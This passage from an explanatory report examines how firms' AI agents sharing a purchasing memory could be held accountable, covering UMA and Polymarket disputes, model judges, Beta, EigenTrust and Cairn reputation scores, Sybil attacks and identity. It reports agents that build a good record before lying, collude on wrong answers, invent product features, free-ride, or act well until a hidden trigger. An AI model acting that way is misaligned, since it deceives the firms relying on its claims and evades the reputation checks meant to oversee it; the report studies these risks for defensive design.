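6. The losing side forfeits its bond, and part of it goes to the winner. Stakers who voted with the minority or didn't vote lose some of their tokens to the majority.

In a shared memory, agent A would put up a bond with its claim about the valve, and the claim would become available to other agents if nobody objected within, say, two days. This takes little work because few claims are disputed. UMA reports that 99.8% go undisputed, while Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, estimates that challengers dispute about 1.5% of proposals. But a claim may go undisputed because nobody has read it, which is likely for an entry about an obscure valve.

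Challenging is also risky. Suppose each side puts up $750 and a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond. The challenger then wins $375 or loses $750, so it needs to be more than two-thirds sure of winning to expect a profit. Winning depends on how the token holders vote, which may differ from the truth.

The vote works like a simple form of peer prediction, because it pays voters for agreeing with the majority. Secret ballots stop voters from copying one another, and the truth is often the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. But if voters expect a wrong answer to win, each can avoid a loss by voting for it.

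### The minerals vote

Polymarket is a prediction market that uses UMA to settle its bets. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In March 2025, they had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. The two governments had not announced an agreement, but between 24 and 25 March the price of "yes" rose from 9 cents to $1, and the market resolved to "yes".

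A challenger disputed this result, but a large holder of UMA tokens then cast enough "yes" votes to keep it in place, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too early and promised clearer rules, but it stood by UMA's voting process and refused refunds.

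The news report *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a different explanation from Tenadome, a pseudonymous Polymarket user, who said nobody manipulated the vote. According to Tenadome, the large holders who decided it voted in every dispute and didn't trade on Polymarket, and many of them had ties to UMA's team. Tenadome accused them of ignoring a clarification of the rules in order to collect their rewards and avoid losing tokens.

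On either account, a few large holders decided a question about the outside world, and their answer went against the available evidence. If Tenadome is right, the design is more at fault than any attacker, because the penalty for voting with the minority gave honest voters a reason to vote for the expected winner.

UMA argues that capturing its vote would cost attackers too much. Stakers have to wait a week to withdraw their tokens, and UMA expects the token's price to collapse in that time if 65% of the stake has voted for a false answer. That argument covers an attacker who owns most of the stake, but a holder with much less can still win if smaller voters follow, and a wrong verdict in one $7 million market may hardly move the price. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts that UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected accusations of manipulation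 in a later dispute over whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. A newer version of UMA's oracle for Polymarket lets only an authorised party settle undisputed answers, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin. Disputes still go to the token holders.

Other disputes have been about what a word means. Traders bet more than $200 million on the suit question, and the final "no" depended on whether a dark jacket and trousers counted as a suit. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a vote on whether opening a service to a small group of testers made it "live". *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that a $345 million market stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement with Iran met the contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. The claim that a reseller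 sells "refurbished" valves could cause the same trouble, since one firm might count a cleaned and retested valve as refurbished and another might not.

Clearer wording may not prevent most disputes, though. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and the best model told them apart only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports and changing events.

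### Experts, models, peers and juries

Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, has its own staff settle each market using sources named in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. Verdicts are quick and it is clear who is responsible for them, but everyone has to trust one company, and its staff can handle only a limited number of markets.

A language model can handle many more claims. Kota tested three models on 1,189 settled Kalshi questions, giving each the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.4%. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models gave up correct answers when confident models disagreed. Wen and colleagues found that the best of five models agreed with UMA's final ruling in 89.6% of 259 disputed markets. This figure measures agreement with UMA's token holders,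 so a model that repeated their mistakes would also score well.

The four ways of judging differ in what they cost, how long they take and how they fail:

| Judge | Cost | Delay | Main ways of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Skilled working time for each claim | Short with a source named in advance, longer if a committee has to meet | Dependence on one organisation, and too few staff for many claims |
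| Model judge | About half a cent per claim for UMA's own bot (Kota) | Short, once the evidence is available | Errors that models share, ambiguous questions, and deception by stronger models |
| Peer mechanism | 2 to 8 seconds of chip time per question, against 1 to 3 for a model judge (Qiu and colleagues), plus any payments to agents | Until enough agents have reported | Copying and collusion, which can pay better than honesty |
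| Jury behind an optimistic oracle | Bonds, rewards and voters' time | 2 hours to 2 days if undisputed, and another 2 to 4 days for a vote (Kota) | Large token holders, voters who follow the expected majority, and false claims that nobody challenges |

Combining model votes with human judgment can reduce both costs and errors. Kota suggests letting models decide only when they all agree with high confidence. They did so on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.9% of those. On the remaining questions, the models' vote was right only about 71% of the time, so people would have to decide those.

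As with automatic attribution, a model's verdict could be enough to mark an entry as disputed, but a person should confirm it before anyone loses money. For the claim about the reseller, the firms could agree beforehand on what counts as refurbished and appoint an inspector they all accept. If the inspector can't tell, the firms can keep the claim in the memory, marked as unresolved, and penalize nobody.

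## Turning past conduct into a reputation score

An inspector's or jury's verdict on a claim is also evidence about the source that made it. A reputation score turns such evidence into a number that C's firm can look up before it relies on A's next entry. Truth discovery infers accuracy from agreement among sources, whereas a reputation score starts from observed outcomes. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding what counts as an outcome and whose reports to accept is harder.

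### Counting good and bad outcomes

Many later scores build on a method from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. If a source has had *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, its score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

This is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. The added numbers are a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing any evidence. Each source in effect starts with one good and one bad outcome, so a newcomer scores 0.5. A source with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. A mixed outcome can add a half to each count. Ratings from different agents can be added together if they are independent.

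The mean doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A source with one good outcome and no bad ones scores 2/3, and so does a source with 199 good outcomes and 99 bad ones. A reader therefore also needs a measure of confidence that grows with the number of outcomes.

A source's reliability can change, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new outcome arrives. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with a factor of 0.5. After five good outcomes, a source scores 0.86 without forgetting and 0.75 with it. One bad outcome then lowers the score to 0.75 without forgetting and 0.50 with it.

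Forgetting also limits how much confidence a source can earn. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of past outcomes (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) never add up to more than 10, so even a source that has never made a mistake can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate repeatedly, and after each episode a language model counts every partner's good and bad actions and cites the rounds where they occurred. Code then computes the score from these counts. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the score still depends on how the model interpreted the transcript.

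### Weighing raters by their own standing

A liar can also lie in its ratings. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving less weight to feedback from raters with poor reputations, and EigenTrust applies this idea to a whole network at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, whose members (called peers) download files from one another and sometimes receive fakes. It works in three steps:

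1. Each peer *i* subtracts its bad downloads from peer *j* from its good ones, which gives *s*ᵢⱼ.
2. The software sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that every peer has the same total amount of trust to give: *c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).
3. It then updates everyone's trust repeatedly, until the values settle, with the formula *t* ← (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*.

Here *t* is the list of trust values and *C* is the table of all the *c*ᵢⱼ. Multiplying by *C*ᵀ passes each peer's trust to the peers it rates well, so a good rating from a trusted peer counts for more. The list *p* divides trust among a few *pre-trusted* peers, such as the network's founders, and *a* is the share of trust that returns to them in each round.

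An example shows why the pre-trusted peers matter. Suppose X and Y collude and trust only each other. A pre-trusted peer P trusts an honest peer H. H gives 90% of its trust to P and 10% to X, which once sent it a good file. If *a* is 0, a little trust passes from H to X in every cycle and never comes back, so X and Y end up with all the trust. If *a* is 0.2, they end up with 15% of it.

In simulations where 40% of the peers were malicious and colluding, about 87% of downloads were fakes without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. The protection fails if a colluder is among the pre-trusted peers, so Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few. Relying on pre-trusted peers is awkward for a community memory because the firms have no common authority and would first have to agree on whom to trust.

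EigenTrust also assumes that peers who supply good files give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues tested an attack by "spies", which supplied only good files but gave all their trust to a second group that supplied only fakes. For every 500 good files the attackers provided, peers downloaded about 5,000 fakes. When each attacker instead supplied a mix of good files and fakes, the figure was about 2,500.

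EigenTrust values are harder to interpret than Beta scores, which estimate how often a source succeeds. An EigenTrust value is only a peer's share of the network's trust, so two peers with equal values may both be excellent or both be mediocre. A value of zero can mean that others have had bad experiences with a peer or no experience with it. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines the two scores to set agents' voting weights in a shared knowledge base.

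### Cairn's ratings

Cairn, the rating service that Chard and colleagues described in September 2026, uses a version of the Beta method. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent, uses it, then rates it. The rating *s* runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). Its weight *w* is 1 if the agent used the resource and 0.5 if the agent only inspected it. An add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a small model write these ratings automatically.

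Cairn keeps two totals for each resource, *α* for good evidence and *β* for bad, and both start at 1. Evidence has a half-life of three days. When a rating arrives *d* days after the previous one, Cairn first fades the old evidence and then adds the new:

*α* ← 1 + (*α* − 1) × 2^(−*d*/3) + *ws*

*β* ← 1 + (*β* − 1) × 2^(−*d*/3) + *w*(1 − *s*)

When an agent asks for the score, Cairn fades the totals to the present and calculates:

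- **Mean:** *μ* = *α* / (*α* + *β*)
- **Amount of evidence:** *n* = *α* + *β* − 2
- **Confidence:** *c* = *n* / (*n* + 3)
- **Score:** *cμ* + (1 − *c*)/2

The last formula pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. One zero rating for a new resource gives *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, so the mean is 1/3, the confidence is 1/4, and the score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.458. A single hostile rater therefore does little damage. Ten zeros at once do much more, but their effect soon fades:

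| Ratings | Mean | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One zero | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.458 |
| Ten zeros at once | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| The same ten, three days later | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| The same ten, nine days later | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Good records fade just as quickly. A resource that receives one perfect rating every day never scores above about 0.72.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with honest, faulty and malicious agents, using a slightly more cautious confidence formula (*n* + 5 instead of *n* + 3). The final scores of faulty agents differed from their true accuracy by only 0.017 on average. Agents that behaved well at first and then began giving wrong answers were caught in 95% of cases. Because a caught agent received few requests, its bad ratings faded and other agents tried it again. It was then caught again, but only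 after giving wrong answers to more agents.

How well Cairn detected liars depended on how agents chose whom to ask. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of liars found with the share of accusations that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| How agents choose whom to ask | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| In proportion to scores | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

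Shutting out low-rated agents stopped new ratings from coming in, so Cairn never gathered enough evidence against the liars. The 0.07 means that the community can't distinguish liars from honest agents that had a bad start. It doesn't measure harm, because a liar can't mislead anyone if nobody asks it anything.

Dishonest raters were a greater danger. Some simulated agents gave every other agent a zero. When these agents were a clear minority, honest ratings outweighed theirs and almost no honest agent was wrongly flagged. As they approached half of the population, nearly all honest agents were flagged. Where one operator can register many agents, that many dishonest raters may be easy to create.

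Even accurate warnings can be hard to find. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and search the written reasons for past ratings to find a suitable resource. Chard and colleagues tested this search on 894 recorded tasks. The resource the agent had used was among the top five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72% of the time otherwise. Reports of failure resemble task descriptions less than reports of success do. An agent should therefore look up a resource by name before using it, because a task search that returns no warning doesn't show that the resource is safe.

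Popularity can't replace such ratings. Among the 5,000 Moltbook agents that Chard and colleagues studied, the judging model's scores barely correlated with the upvotes or "karma" that other users gave the agents.

### Building a record and then exploiting it

A good reputation is worth money, and its owner can use it to commit fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

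Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call one form of this *value imbalance*, where a seller makes many small honest sales and then cheats on a large one. In the valve example, A could write 50 correct entries about washers and then the false one about the valve. A's Beta score would be 51/52, or 0.98, when C read the valve entry, and still 51/53, or 0.96, after the lie was discovered.

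This problem is worse when cheating takes time to discover. In Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, buyers learned only after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, and the seller could keep cheating in the meantime. An agent that falsely claims a valve will last a year may go undetected for a year. A seller that plans to leave the market has even less to lose. Kerr and Cohen's agents used such tactics to cheat successfully under several reputation systems, including the Beta system, without information about which system was in use.

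As one remedy, Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each outcome by the value of the transaction. If a $2,000 order has a weight of 1 and a $2 washer a weight of 0.001, 50 honest washer entries raise A's score only from 0.50 to 0.51. The false valve entry then lowers it to 0.34. But an entry in a shared memory has no fixed price, because one firm may use A's figure to buy a single spare part and another may use it to equip a whole plant. The firms could instead set weights in advance by type of claim, with a high weight for temperature and pressure ratings.

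Kerr and Cohen's system, Basic Trunits, makes sellers commit part of their reputation, measured in trust units, to each sale. The number of units depends on the sale's value, and the market locks them until the buyer reports back. The same units can't support two sales at once, which limits how much a seller can cheat before the first complaint. But an honest sale earns extra units, so a seller with steady business can build up a surplus, lose it by cheating, and still have enough units for its usual sales.

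Another approach is to check an agent's current claim as well as its record. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers ten agents that answer the same question and vote, with more weight for agents that have done well before. If three agents with excellent records collude on a wrong answer, they can outvote the other seven. MiniRep therefore compares each agent's current answer with the others and uses a small model to check its content. If the answer looks poor, the agent's weight is lowered. MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model.

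The benefit was small in the eight coding tests closest to this problem, in which some agents built up a reputation before attacking. MiniRep beat the best rival method by one to three percentage points in five tests, tied in two and lost in one. Its lead was larger on mathematics problems under various attacks, where its accuracy averaged 62%, compared with 54% for the Beta system, its best rival. When nobody attacked, none of the four older reputation systems in the comparison did better than a simple majority vote in mathematics or coding. A source's record adds little when a reader can compare several agents' answers to the same question. It matters more in a purchasing memory, which often has only one entry about a part.

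### A separate record for each kind of work

An agent's record on one type of task is a poor guide to its performance on another that requires different knowledge. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Its example is a security audit of a program that manages $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but its only security experience is ten tasks checked by automated scanners. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success, all reviewed by experts.

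A single score would probably favour the first agent. AgentReputation ignores both agents' debugging records and compares only their security cards. It also gives more weight to evidence from checks that were thorough and hard to manipulate, so the newer agent's 30 expert-reviewed audits outweigh the first agent's ten scanned ones. The system could still give the first agent the job in return for a larger deposit, or offer it less risky audits so that it can build a record.

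Chishti and colleagues have not tested this proposal, but results from MiniRep support its premise. The models ranked differently at recognising emotions, solving mathematics problems and writing code, so the researchers had to rank them separately for each task.

Separate cards leave less evidence on each one. If an agent has 40 checked entries spread evenly over ten types of part, each card has only four. Under Cairn's formula, ignoring decay, the agent's confidence would be 0.93 with one combined record but only 0.57 on each card. The firms could start with a few broad categories, such as dimensions, temperature limits and prices, and split a category only once agents' error rates within it clearly differ. Someone would also have to decide each entry's category, and a source with a poor record on temperature limits would have a reason to label its next claim as something else.

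### Settings for a source of facts

Cairn's settings suit services such as a search tool, which may work one day and fail the next, and whose results the calling agent usually sees immediately. Using a fact, however, may not reveal whether it is true. C might give A's entry a perfect rating because the order went through and the valve arrived on time. Cairn counts direct use twice as heavily as inspection, but for facts those weights should be reversed. Opening the data sheet is better evidence than placing an order, and an order that merely went through should get no weight.

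This problem is easier to avoid with facts, because a firm can check a claim without relying on it. Whoever runs a memory could exclude sources with low scores and still have someone check a random sample of their entries. These checks would supply the kind of evidence that ran out in Cairn's simulation, without putting any orders at risk.

**Decay.** ElSalamouny and colleagues show that giving old evidence less weight makes estimates worse if a source's success rate never changes. It helps when a source changes occasionally and then stays that way for a while, like a server that breaks down. A source of facts is more likely to change when its operator replaces its model, instructions or tools, so the memory could keep old evidence at full weight until then.

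Judging a source's accuracy on facts also takes more evidence than a score with a short half-life can retain. In the first valve example, a careful source that opened the data sheet got 1% of its entries wrong, and a careless one that didn't got 4% wrong. The careless source has a 44% chance of passing 20 checks without an error. After 100 checks, it would average about four errors, and the careful source one. With Cairn's three-day half-life, keeping the equivalent of 100 checks in the score would take about 20 new checks a day.

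How a system forgets past conduct matters when a source stops contributing. Cairn's scores drift back to 0.5, so a liar can recover most of its standing by waiting nine days, as the ten zeros showed. Johnson shrinks the good and bad totals by the same proportion, which lowers the confidence but leaves the mean unchanged. Johnson's method suits facts better, because an agent that wrote false entries in March and nothing since has not shown by June that it has improved.

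A starting score of 0.5 is reasonable for an unknown service that an agent can try with little risk. It is too low for a source of facts if even careless sources are right 96% of the time, since a newcomer would need 23 correct entries in a row to reach 0.96. The memory could start newcomers at the average accuracy of past newcomers, but then a source with a bad record would have more to gain from returning under a new name. A compromise is to show the realistic estimate, mark it as low-confidence, and require a second source before anyone acts on a newcomer's claim.

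**Asymmetry.** One false fact can do more damage than one failed service call, because other agents copy it. This is a reason to punish errors more heavily than the score rewards correct entries. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed such a penalty for online marketplaces where language models write the product listings. Under competitive pressure, these models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even with instructions to be honest. The marketplace sees only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowers a seller's reputation by

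*b*(1 + 3.6*R*) × max(0, *D* − 0.075),

where *R* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, *D* is its complaint rate, and *b* sets the overall severity. A seller with a complaint rate of 5% loses nothing, which protects honest sellers from occasional mistaken complaints. At a rate of 20%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero. The reason is that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so fewer of those it misleads complain. The figure 3.6 comes from an assumption about how quickly this scrutiny falls, which a marketplace can't observe directly. In the simulations, the penalty reduced liars' sales without harming honest sellers. The models themselves invented much less once they also received a prompt to reconsider their behaviour whenever their rating fell.

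Readers of a shared memory will probably also check trusted sources less often. Suppose they check half of a newcomer's entries but only a tenth of a trusted source's. To deter both equally, the penalty for each discovered error would have to be five times as large for the trusted source. The estimate of its accuracy doesn't need this correction, as long as readers also record the checks that found nothing wrong and don't choose entries because they look suspicious. One error in 100 checks suggests a 1% error rate, however many entries went unchecked. The firms should therefore keep two numbers, an unbiased estimate of accuracy for deciding what to believe and a harsher score for deciding penalties. If they used the harsher score for both, a careful source that made one honest mistake could look less reliable than it is, and C might reject its correct figure of 300 °C.

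## Whom to penalize when agents can be copied, altered or replaced

A reputation score is attached to a name, and names are easy to change. After the valve fails and A's score drops, A's operator can abandon the name and return under a new one, which is called *whitewashing*. The operator can also keep the name and replace the model behind it, or run fifty copies of the agent under fifty names. The firms therefore have to decide what a name identifies and whom to penalize when a claim made under it is false.

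### Why newcomers pay for other people's bad records

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how much a community loses when its members can freely change names. In its model, members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheaters get nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a share *α* of the members. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old member with a new name.

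If names are permanent, members can keep everyone honest by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when members can change names freely, because a member can cheat, take a new name, and others will cooperate with it again. The group could instead threaten to stop all cooperation after a single offence, but then one mistake or one malicious member could end cooperation for everyone.

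The arrangement that survives mistakes is to make newcomers pay dues. Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Suppose 10% of members leave each round. A veteran who cheats and changes its name gains 1 now, but if it is still in the group next round, it has to pay dues again and can't collect them from others. The loss cancels the gain if veterans cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff per round then falls from 1 to

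1 − *α* / (2 − *α*) = 1 − 0.1/1.9 = 0.947.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does appreciably better in a large group where mistakes happen, as long as fewer than 30% of members leave each round. Cooperation therefore continues even when members can freely take new names, with a loss of about 5% in this example. The loss rises to 14% if a quarter of the members leave each round, which is a concern for agents that exist only for a short task.

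The same logic limits every penalty in a shared memory. Let *N* be the cost of returning under a new name, including any dues. An operator facing a penalty *L* greater than *N* will abandon the name instead of paying, unless the firms already hold its money. The condition for deterring a lie, *pL* > *g*, therefore becomes

*p* × min(*L*, *N*) > *g*.

Dues can be high enough to deter carelessness. At 5 cents per check, newcomers could pay the $3.33 from the earlier example by checking 67 existing entries. In Friedman and Resnick's model, dues of this kind, which benefit existing members, are better than a slow start that only disadvantages newcomers. But a valve seller that expects to gain $1,000 from a lie, with a 50% chance of discovery, would stay honest only if a new name cost more than $2,000, or 40,000 checks. No honest newcomer would join if it had to do that many.

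Entry fees have a similar drawback, because a fee that deters rich members keeps out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each member one permanent pseudonym, a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. In their illustration, a member writes its chosen pseudonym in a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and that this member has not asked before, then signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, so the member can prove that the intermediary approved the pseudonym, but the intermediary never learns what it is. Software can do the same with encryption.

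The intermediary still has to recognise a returning party. For the purchasing memory, it could issue one identifier per company, though an operator determined to cheat could set up another company.

### Why strangers cannot count one another

In a Sybil attack, one agent uses many names at once, rather than one after another as in whitewashing. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), considered computers that know one another only through messages and have no authority to vouch for them. Two such computers can show that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

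This test has serious limits. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest member the group wants to admit can pass as 1,000 members. Unless all members take the test at the same moment, even a slow computer can collect any number of names by retaking it. Vouching doesn't help much either. If the group admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an operator with three accepted agents can bring in as many more as it likes.

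Douceur concluded that large networks need some authority to certify identities, though that authority may be hard to notice. For example, a system that identifies machines by keys built into their hardware relies on whoever issues those keys.

Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016) describes a related result that Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005. A reputation function is *symmetric* if it depends only on who trusts whom, so that renaming the members doesn't change their scores. No symmetric function can stop members from improving their rank by adding fake members, even if each may add only one. For example, an attacker who can add many fake members can copy the whole network and put its own agent in the place of the best-rated member. The copy has the same structure as the original, so a symmetric function must give the attacker's agent the same score as the original's best-rated member.

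The solution is to measure trust from a particular starting point. Suppose C's firm trusts firm H with orders of up to $500, and H trusts A with up to $50. A can create a thousand agents that praise one another, but C can reach them only through H's link to A. If C never risks more than these limits allow, it risks at most $50 on the whole group. Loiseau calls this approach max-flow, after the maximum amount that can flow through a network of pipes. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to payments between agents.

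Such limits burden honest newcomers, much as dues do, because a firm that nobody trusts yet has a limit of zero. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, examine the underlying trade-off, which is that it is hard to make a reputation system general, independent of any trusted party and resistant to Sybil attacks all at once. They therefore aim to tolerate Sybil attacks instead of preventing them.

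These results apply fully to a memory that anyone can join anonymously. They are less of an obstacle for manufacturing firms, which have addresses, contracts and entries in company registers. Such firms can agree on an authority, but relying on one gives up some of the openness that makes a community memory attractive.

### The argument that agents cannot have a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents, for reasons beyond how easily they can take new names. They describe reputation as a feedback loop in which others observe a party's conduct, rate it, and reward or punish the party, which then adjusts its behaviour. The loop requires someone who persists, behaves consistently, remembers what happened and minds being punished. People roughly meet these conditions because each of them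 has one lasting body. According to Hu and colleagues, language-model agents do not, because operators can swap their parts, their personas shift, their memory can be detached, and anyone who runs them can copy them for almost nothing. They compare giving such an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder.

**Swapped parts.** Hu and colleagues are right that an operator can change an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory while its name and ratings stay the same. Existing systems do little to reveal such changes. For example, Google's A2A, a protocol through which agents communicate, lets each agent publish a description of itself while hiding how it works. But the old ratings can still be useful. When a restaurant replaces its cook, its old ratings become less informative but keep some value, because the same owner chose both cooks.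 Hu and colleagues may also be right that there is no definite answer to whether an agent with a new model is the same agent, but the firms can manage without one if they have a rule for how much of the old evidence to count.

**Shifting personas.** Hu and colleagues cite a study in which telling a model to adopt a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, conversations resembling therapy or philosophy made models drift from their usual persona about seven times as fast. These effects are large, but a purchasing agent receives much the same instructions every day and mostly reads tables. C needs the agent's error rate to stay steady, which the firms can measure with random checks. Their point about deception is harder to answer, because a model can behave well until it meets a particular trigger, with no sign of this in its record. Human sellers cause the same problem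 when they build up a good name before one large fraud, although an agent can do this much faster.

**Detachable memory.** When C's firm lowers A's score, the weights of A's model don't change. At its next session, A won't know about the score unless the harness puts it in the context. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent told it has been punished may express regret, but the lesson disappears when the context is cleared. This is a strong argument against expecting penalties to reform an agent, but not against using its record to predict errors. People can still use a thermometer that reads two degrees too high if they know about the error. Hu and colleagues accept that reputation could serve this purpose in principle but consider it "degraded" for agents, which leaves open how much information it still provides.

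On copying, they rely on the older theorems and overstate one of them. They write that Friedman and Resnick proved cooperation "collapses" when anyone can easily take a new name, but the proof shows that cooperation survives if newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Cheng and Friedman's theorem likewise rules out only symmetric systems. Copying can also help whoever keeps the scores. If fifty copies of one configuration have each had four entries checked, and the firms know that the copies are the same, they have 200 checks on that configuration.

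Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation and leaves the other three problems unsolved. That replacement is an improvement for penalizing false claims, because the deposit belongs to the operator, who remembers losing money even if the agent has no memory of it.

The strongest reply to their argument is that the penalty can fall on the operator. Companies have no bodies either, yet they have reputations. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation depends on people who can lose money, jobs or their liberty. The same is true of an agent whose operator is a company. They expect this link to people to weaken as agents delegate to other agents, until the person blamed had little control over what happened, and eventually to disappear when agents have no owner. That forecast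 is about agents in general, but in the valve case each agent belongs to a firm that chose to join, and the firms can refuse agents without such an owner.

A score can also belong to a verified configuration. Hu and colleagues propose something similar, called configuration binding, in which software ties an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. A reset makes sense only if the reputation was informative beforehand, so their proposal still gives reputation a role, even though they reject it as a mechanism.

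But if every memory change reset an agent's record, no record would build up, because memory changes with almost every task. The firms could leave ordinary memory updates out of the configuration and count only changes to the model, instructions and tools. Even then, an operator could escape a bad record by changing one word of the agent's instructions. Participants in a forum discussion of *ERC-8259*, an early draft of a standard for agent identity, considered three alternatives: forbidding upgrades under the same name, treating each major change as a new agent, or linking the versions so that the new one inherits part of the old score.

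Partial inheritance suits a shared memory best. Suppose the operator's earlier configurations were right 90% of the time, and the firms count that record as 20 checks, 18 correct and 2 incorrect. A new configuration would start with a score of 0.90 and need 30 correct entries in a row to reach 48/50, or 0.96. The operator would gain nothing just by changing the instructions, but a real improvement would raise the score fairly soon.

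### How agents respond to sanctions

Experiments give little reason to expect that agents will correct themselves. Hu and colleagues discuss one of the more encouraging results, from RepuNet (Ren and colleagues, 2025), a system in which simulated agents form reputations and their network of connections changes accordingly. RepuNet succeeded, but in a controlled setting where agents had lasting identities and stable configurations, and nobody tried to manipulate the ratings.

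Other researchers have used public goods games, in which each player can keep its tokens or put them into a shared pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) adapts a version in which four players receive 20 tokens per round, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. A contributed token earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the giver, so each player does best by keeping everything. People usually begin by giving about half, then give less over time. They give more when they can pay to punish one another.

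Teo's agents, which ran on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, did the opposite. Without punishment, their contributions stayed level or rose over the rounds, and adding a punishment stage lowered cooperation. The agents also did not adjust to the number of rounds left, even when Teo pointed out the last one. Teo concludes that they recognised the type of game and followed a fixed approach instead of learning from what happened in it. These models are old and small by current standards, so newer ones may respond differently.

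In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had various models play public goods games with sanctions. Cooperation rose in some groups, fell in some, hardly changed in some, and fluctuated in others. Models trained to reason before answering tended to free ride, taking from the pot without contributing. More capable agents may be better at working out that they can gain by cheating.

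In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of ways to sustain cooperation, showing agents their partners' past conduct helped much less than letting the same agents play together repeatedly. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Giving them more information about a partner's past slightly reduced cooperation. Agreements worked better, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get all the agents to cooperate.

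None of these games involved false claims, and giving away tokens is different from checking a data sheet. Still, a shared memory should not rely on a penalty that improves one model's conduct and worsens another's. Where a bad rating did change behaviour, as in the marketplace simulations by Yang, Wang and colleagues, it did so through text in the model's context. The operator controls that text, and can also change the model, add a checking step or take the agent out of service. Penalties therefore work best when they give the operator a reason to do one of these things.

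### Connecting a name to an operator and its software

An *agent identifier* is a lasting name under which others can look up an agent's record. Some researchers have proposed identifiers modelled on aircraft tail numbers. These could also carry safety certificates, the name of the deploying company and a history of incidents. Hu and colleagues point out that an aircraft needs recertification after a modification, whereas an operator can change an agent without anyone noticing. This is a gap in identifiers, but it doesn't make them useless, since the firms could require a new certificate after each change.

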